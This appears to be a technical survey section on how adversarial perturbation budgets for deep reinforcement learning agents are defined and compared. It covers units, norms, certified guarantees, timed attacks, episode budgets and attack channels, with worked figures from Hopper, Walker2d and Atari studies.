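Image inputs avoid most of these problems because the scaling is the same for every agent. Zhang and colleagues divided pixel values by 255 to scale them to 0–1, so their budget of one pixel step became ε = 1/255. The main danger is confusing the two scales, because a budget of 1 is a single step on the 0–255 scale, but on the 0–1 scale it lets the attacker replace the whole image.

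However, a one-step change in the agent's input does not always correspond to a one-step change on the screen, because Atari agents usually receive a smaller, grayscale copy of each frame, and attacks normally alter this copy. A gradient attack can also produce a change of 0.4 steps, which an 8-bit image cannot store.

Many Atari agents receive the last four frames stacked together, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Each frame then appears in four consecutive observations, and the threat model has to specify whether the attacker may alter it differently each time.

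If the attacker can alter the whole frame stack anew at every step, the same pixel of the same frame can be one intensity level too bright in one observation and one level too dark in the next. This would require access to the agent's stored frames. With the common format of four 84-by-84 frames, the attacker chooses 28,224 pixel values per step. An attacker who can only tamper with the camera feed alters each frame once, on arrival, and the alteration remains until the frame leaves the stack. That attacker chooses 7,056 new values per step.

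An attacker with access to the stack can carry out every attack that is possible through the camera feed, so the worst-case return with stack access is equal or lower. The SA-MDP definition, applied to the whole stack, gives the attacker stack access. Camera-feed access does not fit the definition directly, because the permitted observations then depend on what the attacker did in the previous three steps. Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari agents without frame stacking, so the two forms of access are equivalent in their tests. Anyone comparing these agents with agents that use stacks needs to state which form of access the attacker had, even when ε is 1/255 for both.

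### Whether normalized units are necessary

The best argument for normalized units is that a single ε makes no sense without some rescaling. For Hopper, the ℓ∞ norm compares changes in meters, radians and meters per second. With raw values, measuring height in millimeters instead of meters would make the same ε allow a height change only one thousandth as large. Normalization removes this dependence on units because multiplying sᵢ by a constant also multiplies σᵢ by that constant, which leaves zᵢ unchanged.

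The argument shows that each coordinate needs a scale, but the scale need not come from the agent under test. Any fixed set of reference values dᵢ, with the rule |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ εdᵢ, would also make the budget independent of the choice between meters and millimeters, and it would give every agent the same physical perturbation limits.

The agent's own σᵢ is a reasonable choice for studying how smoothly a network responds to its inputs, because the network receives z. But it is a poor substitute for sensor error, because a joint angle that varies widely does not necessarily have a less accurate sensor than one that hardly moves. Normalization also does not make the coordinates equally important, since equal changes in z can do very different amounts of damage depending on the coordinate.

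### Shared statistics and physical budgets

The DDPG experiments in the 2020 paper already include one remedy. Zhang and colleagues ran an undefended DDPG agent without an attacker, computed the standard deviations of the states it visited, and used them to scale the perturbations. If all agents on a task share these values, undefended and defended agents face the same physical disturbance. If each PPO agent in the paper instead kept its own running statistics, as is usual, the Hopper budget of 0.075 would represent different physical changes in the PPO and DDPG results.

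Shared normalization statistics still depend on the reference agent. On Walker2d, the undefended DDPG agent averaged a return of 1,870, while one version of SA-DDPG averaged 4,540. The spread of a poor walker's joint angles and speeds may be a bad guide to the range a good walker needs. Later authors would also have to reuse the published values, since a new reference agent would have a different σᵢ.

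Budgets in physical units avoid the reference agent altogether. The authors choose a limit δᵢ for each sensor, for instance from its specified accuracy, and convert it for each agent:

εᵢ = δᵢ/σᵢ.

After normalization, a 5 mm limit on height becomes 0.05 for the bounding agent and 0.25 for the shuffling one. Gradient attacks need only a small change to handle a separate limit for each coordinate. Choosing the limits is harder, because Hopper needs 11 and Humanoid needs 376, and simulated robots have no real sensors to base them on.

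An easier step is to keep the conventional ε and publish σᵢ for every tested agent. Readers could then calculate εσᵢ and check whether two agents faced similar disturbances. For Hopper, this would add eleven numbers per agent.

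## Norms and shapes of the perturbation set

An attacker could change all eleven of Hopper's sensor readings a little, or one of them a lot. The norm, which is the rule for combining several changes into one size, determines which attack counts as larger. It also determines the shape of the perturbation set, and a different shape can reverse the ranking of two agents even if the unit and the value of ε stay the same.

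### ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 sets

Let δ = ŝ − s be the change in the observation. Research on adversarial attacks often measures its size in one of these ways:

- The ℓ∞ norm, as before, is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, and the perturbation set is a cube.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance √(Σδᵢ²). The set is a ball, in which a large change to one coordinate leaves less room for changes to the others.
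- The ℓ0 norm counts the coordinates that change at all. A limit of k allows only sparse attacks, on at most k coordinates. The count does not restrict the size of the changes, so authors need a separate cap c on each of them.

The budgets in the earlier sections are ℓ∞ limits. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2017 paper by Pattanaik and colleagues uses an ℓ2 set instead. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) attack their robot agents within ℓ∞ sets but prove guarantees for ℓ2 sets. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) limit the ℓ2 norm of their attacks on HalfCheetah. They mention ℓ0 only as one of the classical norms for attacks on image classifiers, and none of these robot studies uses ℓ0 for its budget.

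A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the norm can change a ranking. Suppose that near a given state, each agent's average action is roughly linear in the observation, with one slope per coordinate. Agent A has a slope of 0.3 in each of eleven coordinates. Agent B has a slope of 2 in one coordinate and 0 in the other ten.

| Perturbation set | Largest change in the action | Agent A | Agent B |
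|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius ε | ε × sum of the absolute slopes | 3.3ε | 2ε |
| ℓ2, radius r | r × square root of the sum of squared slopes | 1.0r | 2r |
| ℓ0, one coordinate, cap c | c × largest absolute slope | 0.3c | 2c |

Agent A is less stable than the other agent under an ℓ∞ attack but more stable under the other attacks. A defense that spreads an agent's reliance over many sensors would therefore do better in an ℓ2 test than in an ℓ∞ test.

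### Converting between the norms

An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the squared changes sum to at most dε², so the ℓ2 distance is at most ε√d. No smaller ℓ2 ball can contain it, because two opposite corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where every coordinate has changed by +ε or every coordinate by −ε, are 2ε√d apart, and a ball containing both must have a radius of at least half that distance.

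| Observation | d | ε | ε√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.249 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.206 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 0.618 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 1.45 |
| One 84×84 frame | 7,056 | 1/255 | 0.33 |
| Four 84×84 frames | 28,224 | 1/255 | 0.66 |

The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the cube has radius ε, because no coordinate can change by more than the total ℓ2 distance.

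At these limiting ℓ2 radii, one set just fits inside the other, but the two tests are not equivalent. For Hopper, the enclosing ball has about 490 times the cube's volume and lets the attacker move a single reading by up to 0.249 instead of 0.075. The ball inside the cube fills less than a thousandth of the cube's volume. At any ℓ2 radius between these limits, each set contains some attacks that the other excludes.

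Schott and colleagues use a budget in that range, allowing an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.3 on HalfCheetah, where the usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.15. If the units match, their attacker can move one reading twice as far as the usual attacker, but can move all 17 at once by only 0.073 each, about half the usual amount. Readers therefore can't tell from the two budgets alone which test is harder.

### Guarantees for ℓ2 balls

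Randomized smoothing is the main source of ℓ2 budgets in this field. The agent makes several copies of its observation, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and combines the resulting decisions. The standard proofs cover an ℓ2 ball because the noise has the same spread in every direction. Sun and colleagues found that agents smoothed only at test time lost much of their nominal return, so they also trained agents with the noise. Their S-PPO agent takes the median of the actions it computes from the noisy copies.

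For Walker2d they prove lower bounds on the return at ℓ2 budgets of 0.002 to 0.01 per step. The corners of the conventional ℓ∞ cube for Walker2d are 0.206 from its center, which is 21 to 103 times these budgets. Their definition of the budget gives no unit. Their PPO code builds on the SA-PPO code, which normalizes observations, so the budgets and the corner distance are probably both in standard deviations.

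Sun and colleagues also attacked these agents, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 on Walker2d instead of the usual 0.05. Each row shows S-PPO combined with a different defense, and the last column gives the lowest average return under four attacks.

| Defense combined with S-PPO | Guaranteed return, ℓ2 0.002 | Guaranteed return, ℓ2 0.01 | Lowest attacked return, ℓ∞ 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,496 | 4,420 | 4,026 |
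| WocaR-RL | 4,345 | 4,296 | 3,867 |
| ATLA | 4,781 | 1,746 | 2,170 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,364 | 1,100 | 144 |
| RADIAL | 1,648 | 550 | 689 |

The agent trained with PA-ATLA has a guaranteed return of 1,100 but a return of 144 under attack. The two results are consistent because the attacker in the last column can reach points 31 times as far from the true state as the guarantee covers. A guarantee at an ℓ2 radius of 0.01 covers a full ℓ∞ cube only up to ε = 0.0024.

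The attack result does not imply the guarantee either, because an attack gives only an upper estimate of the worst-case return. A proven lower bound for the ℓ∞ cube would hold for the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.01 too, since the ball lies inside the cube. The columns also describe different quantities. The guarantee concerns a percentile of the return for an agent that acts on one noisy copy of each observation, while the attacked return is an average for an agent that takes the median over several copies.

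The proof itself keeps the certified budgets small. It converts the budget per step into a total B = ε√H over an episode of H = 1,000 steps. If Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, the guaranteed value for percentile p is the return at percentile

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

among episodes with noise and no attack. With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee for the median is roughly the 6th percentile of those episodes. Near ε = 0.02 the formula requires a return that fewer than one episode in a thousand falls below, and Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes. At ε = 0.206 it gives a percentile that no feasible number of episodes could estimate.

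The contrast between the norms is even clearer in Atari. S-DQN, the smoothed version of DQN, has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.1044 on Pong when built on a RADIAL agent. This radius allows an attacker to change one pixel by 27 steps of brightness, or every pixel of a single frame by 0.3 steps. The certificate therefore does not cover the standard test, in which every pixel may change by a full step.

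No agent could have obtained a much larger radius in that experiment. The formula is

R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁ − Δ) − Φ⁻¹(q₂ + Δ)],

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of noisy copies for which the agent prefers its first and second choice of action, and Δ is a margin for sampling error. With 100 copies Δ is 0.12, and σ is 0.1 for Pong. Even if every copy leads to the same action, R reaches only 0.116.

### Perturbations of equal size and unequal effect

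ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 limits treat all coordinates alike. If only one coordinate changes, by 0.4, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are both 0.4 and the ℓ0 norm is 1, whichever coordinate it is. Chen and colleagues showed why this is a problem by shifting one Hopper reading at a time. Each entry below is an average over 20 episodes of one PPO agent, whose return without noise was 3,547.9.

| Shifted reading | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
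|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 3,282.5 | 2,169.2 | 1,501.0 | 1,093.8 |
| Torso angle | 3,580.5 | 3,575.7 | 3,468.9 | 3,583.8 |
| Vertical velocity | 3,435.4 | 3,035.1 | 1,967.7 | 994.7 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,475.6 | 3,395.5 | 1,627.0 | 414.6 |
| Foot joint velocity | 3,580.4 | 2,966.1 | 2,523.7 | 1,744.4 |

Which reading matters most depends on the size of the shift. At +0.2, shifting the height reading does the most damage and shifting the angular velocity reading does hardly any, but at +0.4, shifting the angular velocity reading does the most, so a single set of coordinate weights would not fit both shift sizes.

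The table does not state whether the shifts apply to raw or normalized readings. They probably apply to normalized readings, because a raw shift of 0.4 in the torso angle would be an error of 23 degrees, which the agent probably could not cope with. The test also covers only constant, positive shifts. An attacker who varied the sign from step to step might do damage through the torso angle as well.

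Images raise the same problem in a stronger form. In a game where a white ball of four pixels moves on a black background, an attacker who displays the ball somewhere else changes eight pixels by the full brightness range. This change has an ℓ2 norm of √8, or 2.8, and the largest possible ℓ∞ norm, 1. Brightening the whole 84×84 frame by 10/255 of that range gives an ℓ2 norm of 3.3 and an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.04. The brightening is therefore the larger change in ℓ2 norm, though the agent needs a different action only when the ball has moved. Moving the ball is the larger change in ℓ∞ norm, but an ℓ∞ budget large enough to allow it also allows every possible image.

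Some researchers therefore generate altered images with diffusion models, neural networks that produce realistic pictures by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, uses them to create realistic images that differ in meaning from the originals. No ℓp ball describes the set of such images. The images available to the attacker depend on the trained generator, so another laboratory would need the same generator to repeat the test.

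### Limits derived from the loss of return

PD-NUUS (performance-degradation non-uniform uncertainty set) is the method by which Chen and colleagues turn a permitted loss of return into a perturbation set. It gives each coordinate its own limit rᵢ(s), which may differ from state to state:

B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ rᵢ(s) for every i}.

This set is a box with sides of unequal length. The method looks for the largest boxes, measured by the sum of the limits and averaged over the states that the agent visits, for which no attacker can reduce the discounted return by more than a tolerance β. An exact solution is out of reach, so the calculation uses approximations:

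1. The advantage of an action is the amount by which it beats the policy's average action in the same state. The loss of return equals −1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the actions taken under attack.
2. This average should run over the states that the agent visits under attack, which nobody knows in advance. The method uses the states of unattacked episodes instead. To compensate, it adds a penalty of α times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the attack changes the distribution of actions. The result is the surrogate constraint.
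3. For small perturbations, the surrogate is roughly a quadratic function of δ. The method bounds the interactions between coordinates from above, which leaves two numbers per coordinate: gᵢ(s), the slope of the expected advantage, and Mᵢ(s), a bound on the curvature.
4. The largest permitted box then has a closed form:

rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|)/Mᵢ(s).

The constant κ depends on the agent and on the tolerance β, and the experimenter estimates it from unattacked episodes. A reading gets a tight limit if a small error in it makes the actions worse, or if errors in it change the actions strongly. When the slopes are small, κ grows with the square root of β, so quadrupling β doubles the limits. For undefended PPO on Hopper, κ rises from 0.458 at β = 5 to 1.279 at β = 40, close to this prediction.

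Chen and colleagues prove that the loss can exceed β by at most γ²G²/(2α(1 − γ)³), where G is the largest absolute advantage. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.15, their values for undefended PPO on Hopper, the bound is 3.3 million times G². The agent's discounted return is 269, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice, and the support for the method comes from experiments.

### How well the tolerance held

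The experiments cover PPO, SA-PPO, ATLA and WocaR-RL agents on three tasks, with four training runs per combination. Chen and colleagues attacked every agent with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and PA-AD, first inside cubes and then inside the new boxes. The table gives the largest loss of discounted return among the four attacks. Without an attack, discounted returns lie between 256 and 422.

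| Task | Agent | Cube, ε = 0.05 | Cube, ε = 0.15 | Boxes, β = 20 | Boxes, β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 52.0 | 168.9 | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| | SA-PPO | 0.6 | 0.6 | 14.6 | 30.8 |
| | ATLA | 17.3 | 103.0 | 24.5 | 127.7 |
| | WocaR-RL | 1.2 | 25.7 | 9.3 | 21.7 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 84.8 | 321.2 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| | SA-PPO | 0.6 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| | ATLA | 32.6 | 171.9 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
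| | WocaR-RL | 6.6 | 30.5 | 19.9 | 44.4 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 50.3 | 162.3 | 60.5 | 105.6 |
| | SA-PPO | 1.0 | 50.3 | 15.4 | 128.3 |
| | ATLA | 49.0 | 165.1 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| | WocaR-RL | 2.9 | 135.2 | 16.7 | 50.0 |

On HalfCheetah, the same ε of 0.15 caused a loss 33 times as large for one agent as for another, while at β = 20 all four losses stayed below 20. Over four values of β, the loss stayed within the tolerance in 37 of 48 cases. Seven of the eleven cases that exceeded it were on Walker2d, and five of the eleven were at β = 40, where the boxes are largest and the small-perturbation approximation is least reliable. The four attacks can miss the worst case, so a stronger attacker might push the loss past the tolerance in more cases.

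The method removes the need to choose ε by hand, but it also requires a separate value of α for each agent and task. On Hopper these values range from 0.0075 for ATLA to 0.25 for SA-PPO. Chen and colleagues chose them empirically, using diagnostics from unattacked episodes, and the results are sensitive to the choice. For WocaR-RL on Hopper at β = 40, the loss under PA-AD was 189.0 with α = 0.15 and 21.7 with α = 0.2. For ATLA, raising α from the selected 0.0075 to 0.02 would have cut the loss from 127.7 to 17.7.

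The closed form stops being valid when a poor α makes many limits hit their cap of 2.5. The method also requires an estimate of each action's advantage, which standard PPO training does not provide. Chen and colleagues trained an extra network alongside each agent to estimate it and switched off the official code's reward normalization. Calculating the boxes for an agent that someone else has published would first require such a network.

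Another weakness is that β limits the discounted return. At γ = 0.99, a robot that earns steady rewards and falls after 500 of 1,000 steps loses half its episode return but less than 1 percent of its discounted return. On Hopper at β = 20, PA-AD lowered SA-PPO's discounted return by only 7.2 points, well within the tolerance, but lowered its episode return from 3,203 to 1,803, a loss of 44 percent. This attack is not mild when measured by the undiscounted scores used in the robustness literature.

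### Attacks that leave some reward attainable

Schott and colleagues adapt the attack for a different purpose, training robust agents. A fixed budget causes trouble in training because it may be harmless in one place and ruinous in another. In their example, an agent on open ground can recover from badly corrupted observations, but the same corruption on a narrow bridge makes crossing impossible, and the agent learns nothing from the attempt.

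Their rule preserves a share ρ (the paper's α) of the return that is at stake. For every state and action, the attack must satisfy

Q(attack) ≥ Q(worst) + ρ[Q(none) − Q(worst)].

Each Q is the highest expected return a policy could achieve after adapting to the chosen attack, to the worst attack in the full set, or to no attack. If an agent could earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, ρ = 0.6 requires that a return of at least 68 remain achievable under the chosen attack. The attacked agent may earn less than 68 because it may not have adapted yet. PD-NUUS instead limits how much return the current agent loses before it adapts.

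Nobody can compute the best adapted policy for a task like HalfCheetah, so the method uses a slightly older copy of the agent instead. A neural network estimates this copy's return for different attack sizes. At each state, the method finds the largest size that meets the condition, then draws the actual size from a random distribution scaled by that value. The attack's direction comes from a gradient that points toward actions with a low expected return.

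Schott and colleagues first tested the rule on a fixed SAC agent and found that a smaller ρ led to larger average perturbations and lower returns, as intended. They then continued the agent's training under attack for 30 million steps. Values of ρ between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns across a wide range of attack sizes, and 0.6 gave the best. Agents trained at one constant attack size did well at that size, but not at much smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes helped, though less than the adaptive rule.

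These results come from one task with three training runs per setting, and the main comparison uses the same gradient attack in training and testing. They don't show how the agents would perform against a learned attacker such as PA-AD.

### Comparing agents that face different sets

A perturbation set tailored to one agent is useful for finding that agent's weak points. Chen and colleagues can show which readings a Hopper agent can tolerate large errors in, and how this changes from state to state. Tailored sets make it harder to rank agents, because each agent faces a different attacker.

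Their Hopper results show that the returns can be misleading. With a cube of ε = 0.15, undefended PPO lost 168.9 points of discounted return and SA-PPO lost 0.6. With boxes at β = 40 and the PA-AD attack, PPO kept an episode return of 2,490 and SA-PPO only 1,198. The undefended agent appears twice as good because the boxes allowed larger errors for SA-PPO in nearly every coordinate. Chen and colleagues treat the differences at a fixed ε as a flaw of the ℓ∞ norm, but a ranking needs those differences.

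The alternative score, box size, generally increases as α decreases, which makes the agent look more robust. Authors could guard against this by requiring the measured loss to stay below β, but that check would only be as strong as the attacks used to measure the loss. If an agent survived because the PA-AD attacker trained badly, it would be credited with boxes that are too large.

Another option is to calculate the limits rᵢ(s) from one reference agent and apply them to every agent in the comparison. This would keep a separate limit for each reading and state while giving all agents the same attacker. But the limits would be tight where the reference agent is fragile, so an agent with different weak points could face an easier or harder test.

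Schott and colleagues avoided the problem by using the adaptive attack only in training and to test the rule itself. They compared the trained agents under the same series of fixed ℓ2 perturbation sizes.

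## How often the attacker acts and what it may change

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker alters the agent's observation at every time step. Other studies limit the attack frequency, the share of time steps at which the attacker acts. Some let the attacker change something other than the observation, such as the agent's action or the friction of the floor. Papers report all of these results as robustness.

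An attacker who may act at every step can also skip steps, so at the same ε, limiting how often the attacker acts can't lower the worst-case return. But experiments test particular attacks rather than the worst case, so a few well-timed perturbations can do as much damage as a simple attack at every step.

### Timed attacks on Atari agents

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues perturbed every frame their Atari agents received. Two other studies that year examined whether an attacker needs to perturb them all.

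Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked an A3C agent playing Pong. They used FGSM (fast gradient sign method), which takes a single gradient step and moves every pixel up or down by ε. Their ε was 0.001, or about a quarter of a pixel step if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They compared four schedules:

| Schedule | Frames altered | Effect on the agent |
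|---|---|---|
| New perturbation at every frame | All | Strong |
| Perturbation at every tenth frame, the rest clean | 125 per episode | Weak |
| New perturbation at every tenth frame, reused until the next | All | As strong as at every frame |
| Perturbation only when the agent's value estimate exceeds 1.4 | 120 per episode | Strong |

The last schedule concentrates the attack on the moments that matter most, because the value estimate rises when the agent is close to scoring. With about the same number of perturbations, it did far more damage than the fixed interval. "An attack every tenth frame" could describe either of the two middle schedules, although one barely worked and the other matched the full attack.

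Later descriptions of this experiment changed its threat model. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) and *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) both present it as an attack during training, but Kos and Song attacked an agent that had already finished training. Behzadan and Munir's own experiments use a random schedule, in which each observation has a fixed probability of attack. With a probability of 0.1, the attacker acts 100 times on average in a 1,000-step episode, but the count usually falls between about 80 and 120.

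Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the strategically timed attack. In principle, their attacker chooses at most Γ steps of an episode, and a perturbation for each, so as to minimize the return. The number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so in practice the attacker uses a simple rule. It acts when

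c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s) ≥ β,

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. A large c means that the agent strongly prefers one action to another, which suggests that the choice matters. In Pong, c is large when the ball is about to reach the paddle and small when it is far away. For DQN agents, Lin and colleagues first converted the estimated returns into probabilities.

At each chosen step, the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the agent take its least preferred action. The budget was 0.007 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 1.8 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Across five Atari games and two types of agent, A3C and DQN, this timed attack lowered the return as much as attacking at every step, while acting at 25 percent of the steps on average.

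### Interpreting the 25 percent figure

Lin and colleagues found this rate after the fact, by trying several values of β and choosing the lowest attack rate that matched the every-step attack. A real attacker with a limit of 25 percent would first need practice episodes to find a suitable β, and the right value may differ between games.

The figure also includes only the steps at which the attacker alters something, but the attacker must read every observation and run the agent's network on it to calculate c. An attacker who could reach the sensor only a quarter of the time would miss many of the important moments.

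Frame stacking complicates the count further, because each observation the agents received contained four frames. If an attacker altered every fourth frame of the camera feed, every observation would contain one altered frame. The attack frequency would be 25 percent if counted by frame and 100 percent if counted by observation.

The percentage of steps attacked also depends on the length of the episode. Suppose an attack alters 50 steps and ends the game after 200. It has altered 25 percent of the steps in that episode, but 50 steps are only 5 percent of a normal episode of 1,000 steps.

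### Selective attacks on robots

Lin and colleagues' rule does not transfer directly to Gaussian policies such as PPO's on Hopper. If the standard deviation is fixed, the peak of the density has the same height in every state and its lowest value is practically zero, so c never changes. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* criticizes earlier timing rules for lacking a theoretical basis and proposes the Tentative Frame Attack, a timed attack for continuous control.

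*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses "selective" in another sense. Its attack, STAR, acts at every step but concentrates on certain coordinates. A neural network marks each coordinate of the current state as critical or redundant. The attacker then moves critical coordinates by βε and redundant ones by (1 − β)ε, in directions given by a gradient. The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the threshold in the timed attack. With β = 0.75, a critical coordinate moves three times as far as a redundant one.

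The paper tests STAR on two simulated four-legged robots. On Aliengo, with ε = 0.025, STAR lowered the average reward per step from 0.941 to 0.622, a loss of 34 percent, while the best other attack caused a loss of 28 percent. On ANYmal, with ε = 0.1, STAR lowered the reward from 1.141 to 0.714, a loss of 37.4 percent. The paper incorrectly reports this loss as 45.4 percent, apparently because it divides ANYmal's loss by Aliengo's unattacked reward.

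STAR trains against the agent before the test, while all the attacks it was compared with were random noise or gradient attacks without such training. The results therefore support choosing coordinates carefully, but they do not show that STAR is stronger than learned attackers such as SA-RL or PA-AD. They also provide no evidence about the effect of attack frequency, which was 100 percent throughout.

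### Budgets per step and per episode

Let δₜ be the change in the observation at step t of an episode with H steps. A per-step budget limits each change separately:

||δₜ||₂ ≤ ε for every t.

An episode budget limits the total disturbance. The version that Sun and colleagues use in their proofs treats all the changes in an episode as one long vector and limits its ℓ2 norm:

√(Σ||δₜ||₂²) ≤ B.

If the attacker makes a change of size ε at every step, the squares add up to Hε², so B = ε√H. The attacker could also spend the same B on only k steps. With equal changes, each could have size

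B/√k = ε√(H/k).

An attacker who acts at k = 250 of H = 1,000 steps may make each change as large as 2ε, twice the limit for an attacker who acts at every step.

This factor of two comes from adding up squares. Other ways to limit the episode give different results:

| Limit on the episode | Total for changes of size ε at all 1,000 steps | Size allowed at 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacked steps, with a cap of ε on each | 1,000 steps | ε |
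| Square root of the summed squares | 31.6ε | 2ε |
| Sum of the sizes | 1,000ε | 4ε |

Lin and colleagues kept the cap on each step the same at every attack rate, so attacking less often did not allow larger changes. If the individual changes had the same ℓ2 size in both attacks, acting a quarter as often would halve the total as measured by B.

A guarantee for an episode budget holds however the attacker divides the budget among steps. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the squared budget B² is 0.1. The conventional ℓ∞ attack on Walker2d can change each of 17 readings by 0.05, using up to 17 × 0.05² = 0.0425 of B² per step. If the units match, the guarantee of Sun and colleagues covers a full-strength conventional attack at any two steps, but not at three.

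The per-step attacker is more restricted because its changes always fit within B, but it cannot save unused budget for a larger change later. The worst-case return is therefore the same or lower under the episode budget. Finding that return is also a different problem, because the best perturbation depends on how much budget remains. The standard SA-MDP attacker considers only the current state, so the remaining budget would have to be added to the state.

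### Temporally coupled attackers

A temporally coupled attacker has a second limit, on how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next:

||δₜ||∞ ≤ ε and ||δₜ − δₜ₋₁||∞ ≤ η.

Limiting both the size of the perturbation (ε) and how much it can change between steps (η) models a drifting sensor better than independent perturbations do. With ε = 0.075 and η = 0.015, moving a reading's error from +0.075 to −0.075 takes ten steps, compared with one step if the perturbations are independent. If η is 0, the attacker has to keep one fixed offset for the whole episode, and if η is 2ε or more, the limit on change has no effect.

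An independent attacker can use every sequence of perturbations available to a coupled attacker with the same ε, so an agent's worst-case return against the coupled attacker is at least as high as against the independent one. If one defense keeps a return of 2,500 against a coupled attacker and another keeps 1,500 against an independent one, the difference may come entirely from η. If a coupled attack does more damage than an independent attack on the same agent, the search for the independent attack did not find the strongest one.

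The reuse test by Kos and Song gives a rough idea of how much an attacker loses by changing its perturbation less often. Holding each perturbation for ten frames barely weakened the attack. However, the attacker could still change its perturbation arbitrarily within its budget every tenth frame, so it was not temporally coupled in the sense above. The result also comes from a single game whose background changes little.

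### Observations, actions, physics, state and reward

The channel is the part of the decision problem that the attacker may alter. The budget has a different meaning in each channel:

| Channel | What the attacker changes | Typical unit of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The agent acts on s + δ, while the true state remains s | Normalized units, sensor units or pixel steps |
| Actions | The environment executes a + δ or an action of the attacker's choice | Torque, share of the action range, or number of steps under the attacker's control |
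| Forces and physical parameters | The simulator adds a push or uses another mass or friction | Newtons, kilograms or percent of the normal value |
| Real state | The episode continues from an altered state, which the agent sees correctly | Distance moved or number of objects changed |
| Reward | The learning algorithm receives a false reward | Number of false rewards or size of the change |

STAR attacks observations. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) covers attacks on actions. It trains a driving agent in a car-racing simulator, where the agent drives for m steps and an adversary then drives for n steps, in a repeating cycle. The adversary may choose any of the nine available actions, so the only limit is on how many steps it controls. The damage it can do depends on whether those steps are consecutive, as well as on their share of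 the total, n/(m + n). Ten bad actions in a row can cause a crash that ten isolated ones would not, which is why Pan and colleagues gave the adversary several steps at a time.

The same paper describes an earlier method, RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), in which the adversary varies a few physical parameters such as mass or friction. A budget for these changes might allow the mass to vary by 20 percent. If the adversary pushes the robot instead, the budget needs to limit both the force in newtons and how long it lasts, because the same force changes the robot's speed ten times as much if it lasts ten times as long.

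Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, alter the real state of Overcooked, a cooking game. The attacker acts once, before the episode begins, and can place an onion or a dish on an empty counter or put onions into an empty pot. Each of these changes uses one unit of the budget, regardless of how many onions go into the pot. The altered state must also be reachable from the normal starting state. The agent observes the altered kitchen accurately but may not have seen one like it in training.

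*The Faults in Our Pi Stars* describes an attack on the rewards of an agent that learns from batches of stored experience. In each batch, the attacker finds the reward with the greatest influence on the training loss and flips its sign. The number of flips is a poor measure of how much the rewards change, since flipping a reward of 10 changes it by 20 and flipping a reward of 0 changes nothing. This attack only works during training, because an agent with a fixed policy no longer uses its rewards.

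### A combined budget for observations and actions

An attacker that can perturb two channels needs a budget for each, and anyone who wants a single number must also choose how to combine them. In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) attack teams of agents that chase prey in a simple simulated world. Their attacker first perturbs the observations by up to ε_s and then the resulting actions by up to ε_a. They define the total budget as ε_s + ε_a and test five totals, each split eleven ways.

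In a team of three agents, a joint attack with ε_s = ε_a = 0.03 did about as much damage as an attack on observations alone with ε_s = 0.04. Which attack needed the smaller budget depends on the formula:

| Combined budget | Joint attack | Observations only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Square root of the summed squares | 0.042 | 0.04 |
| Larger of the two | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Under Guo and colleagues' own definition, the joint attack's total is 50 percent larger, but they call the attack stealthier because no single coordinate changes by more than 0.03. The total also depends on the units. Expressing actions in a unit half as large would double ε_a and raise the joint total to 0.09 without changing the attack.

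The main comparison gives the joint attacker a larger total budget, with both ε_s = 0.02 and ε_a = 0.05, while each single-channel attacker has only one of these. The joint attack did more damage than both gradient-based single-channel attacks in 10 of 12 tests on undefended agents, but having both budgets should give it some advantage. In the test with the largest percentage loss, it lowered the team's reward from 194.7 to 175.4. Random perturbations of both channels lowered the reward to 177.2, and the difference between the two results is well within the sampling error.

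### What the attacker knows

The opposite of a white-box attack is a "black-box" attack, in which the attacker lacks the agent's network. These labels combine several kinds of access. For the attacks on PPO introduced at the start, the requirements are:

| Attack | Policy's weights | Agent's value function | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | No | Yes | No |
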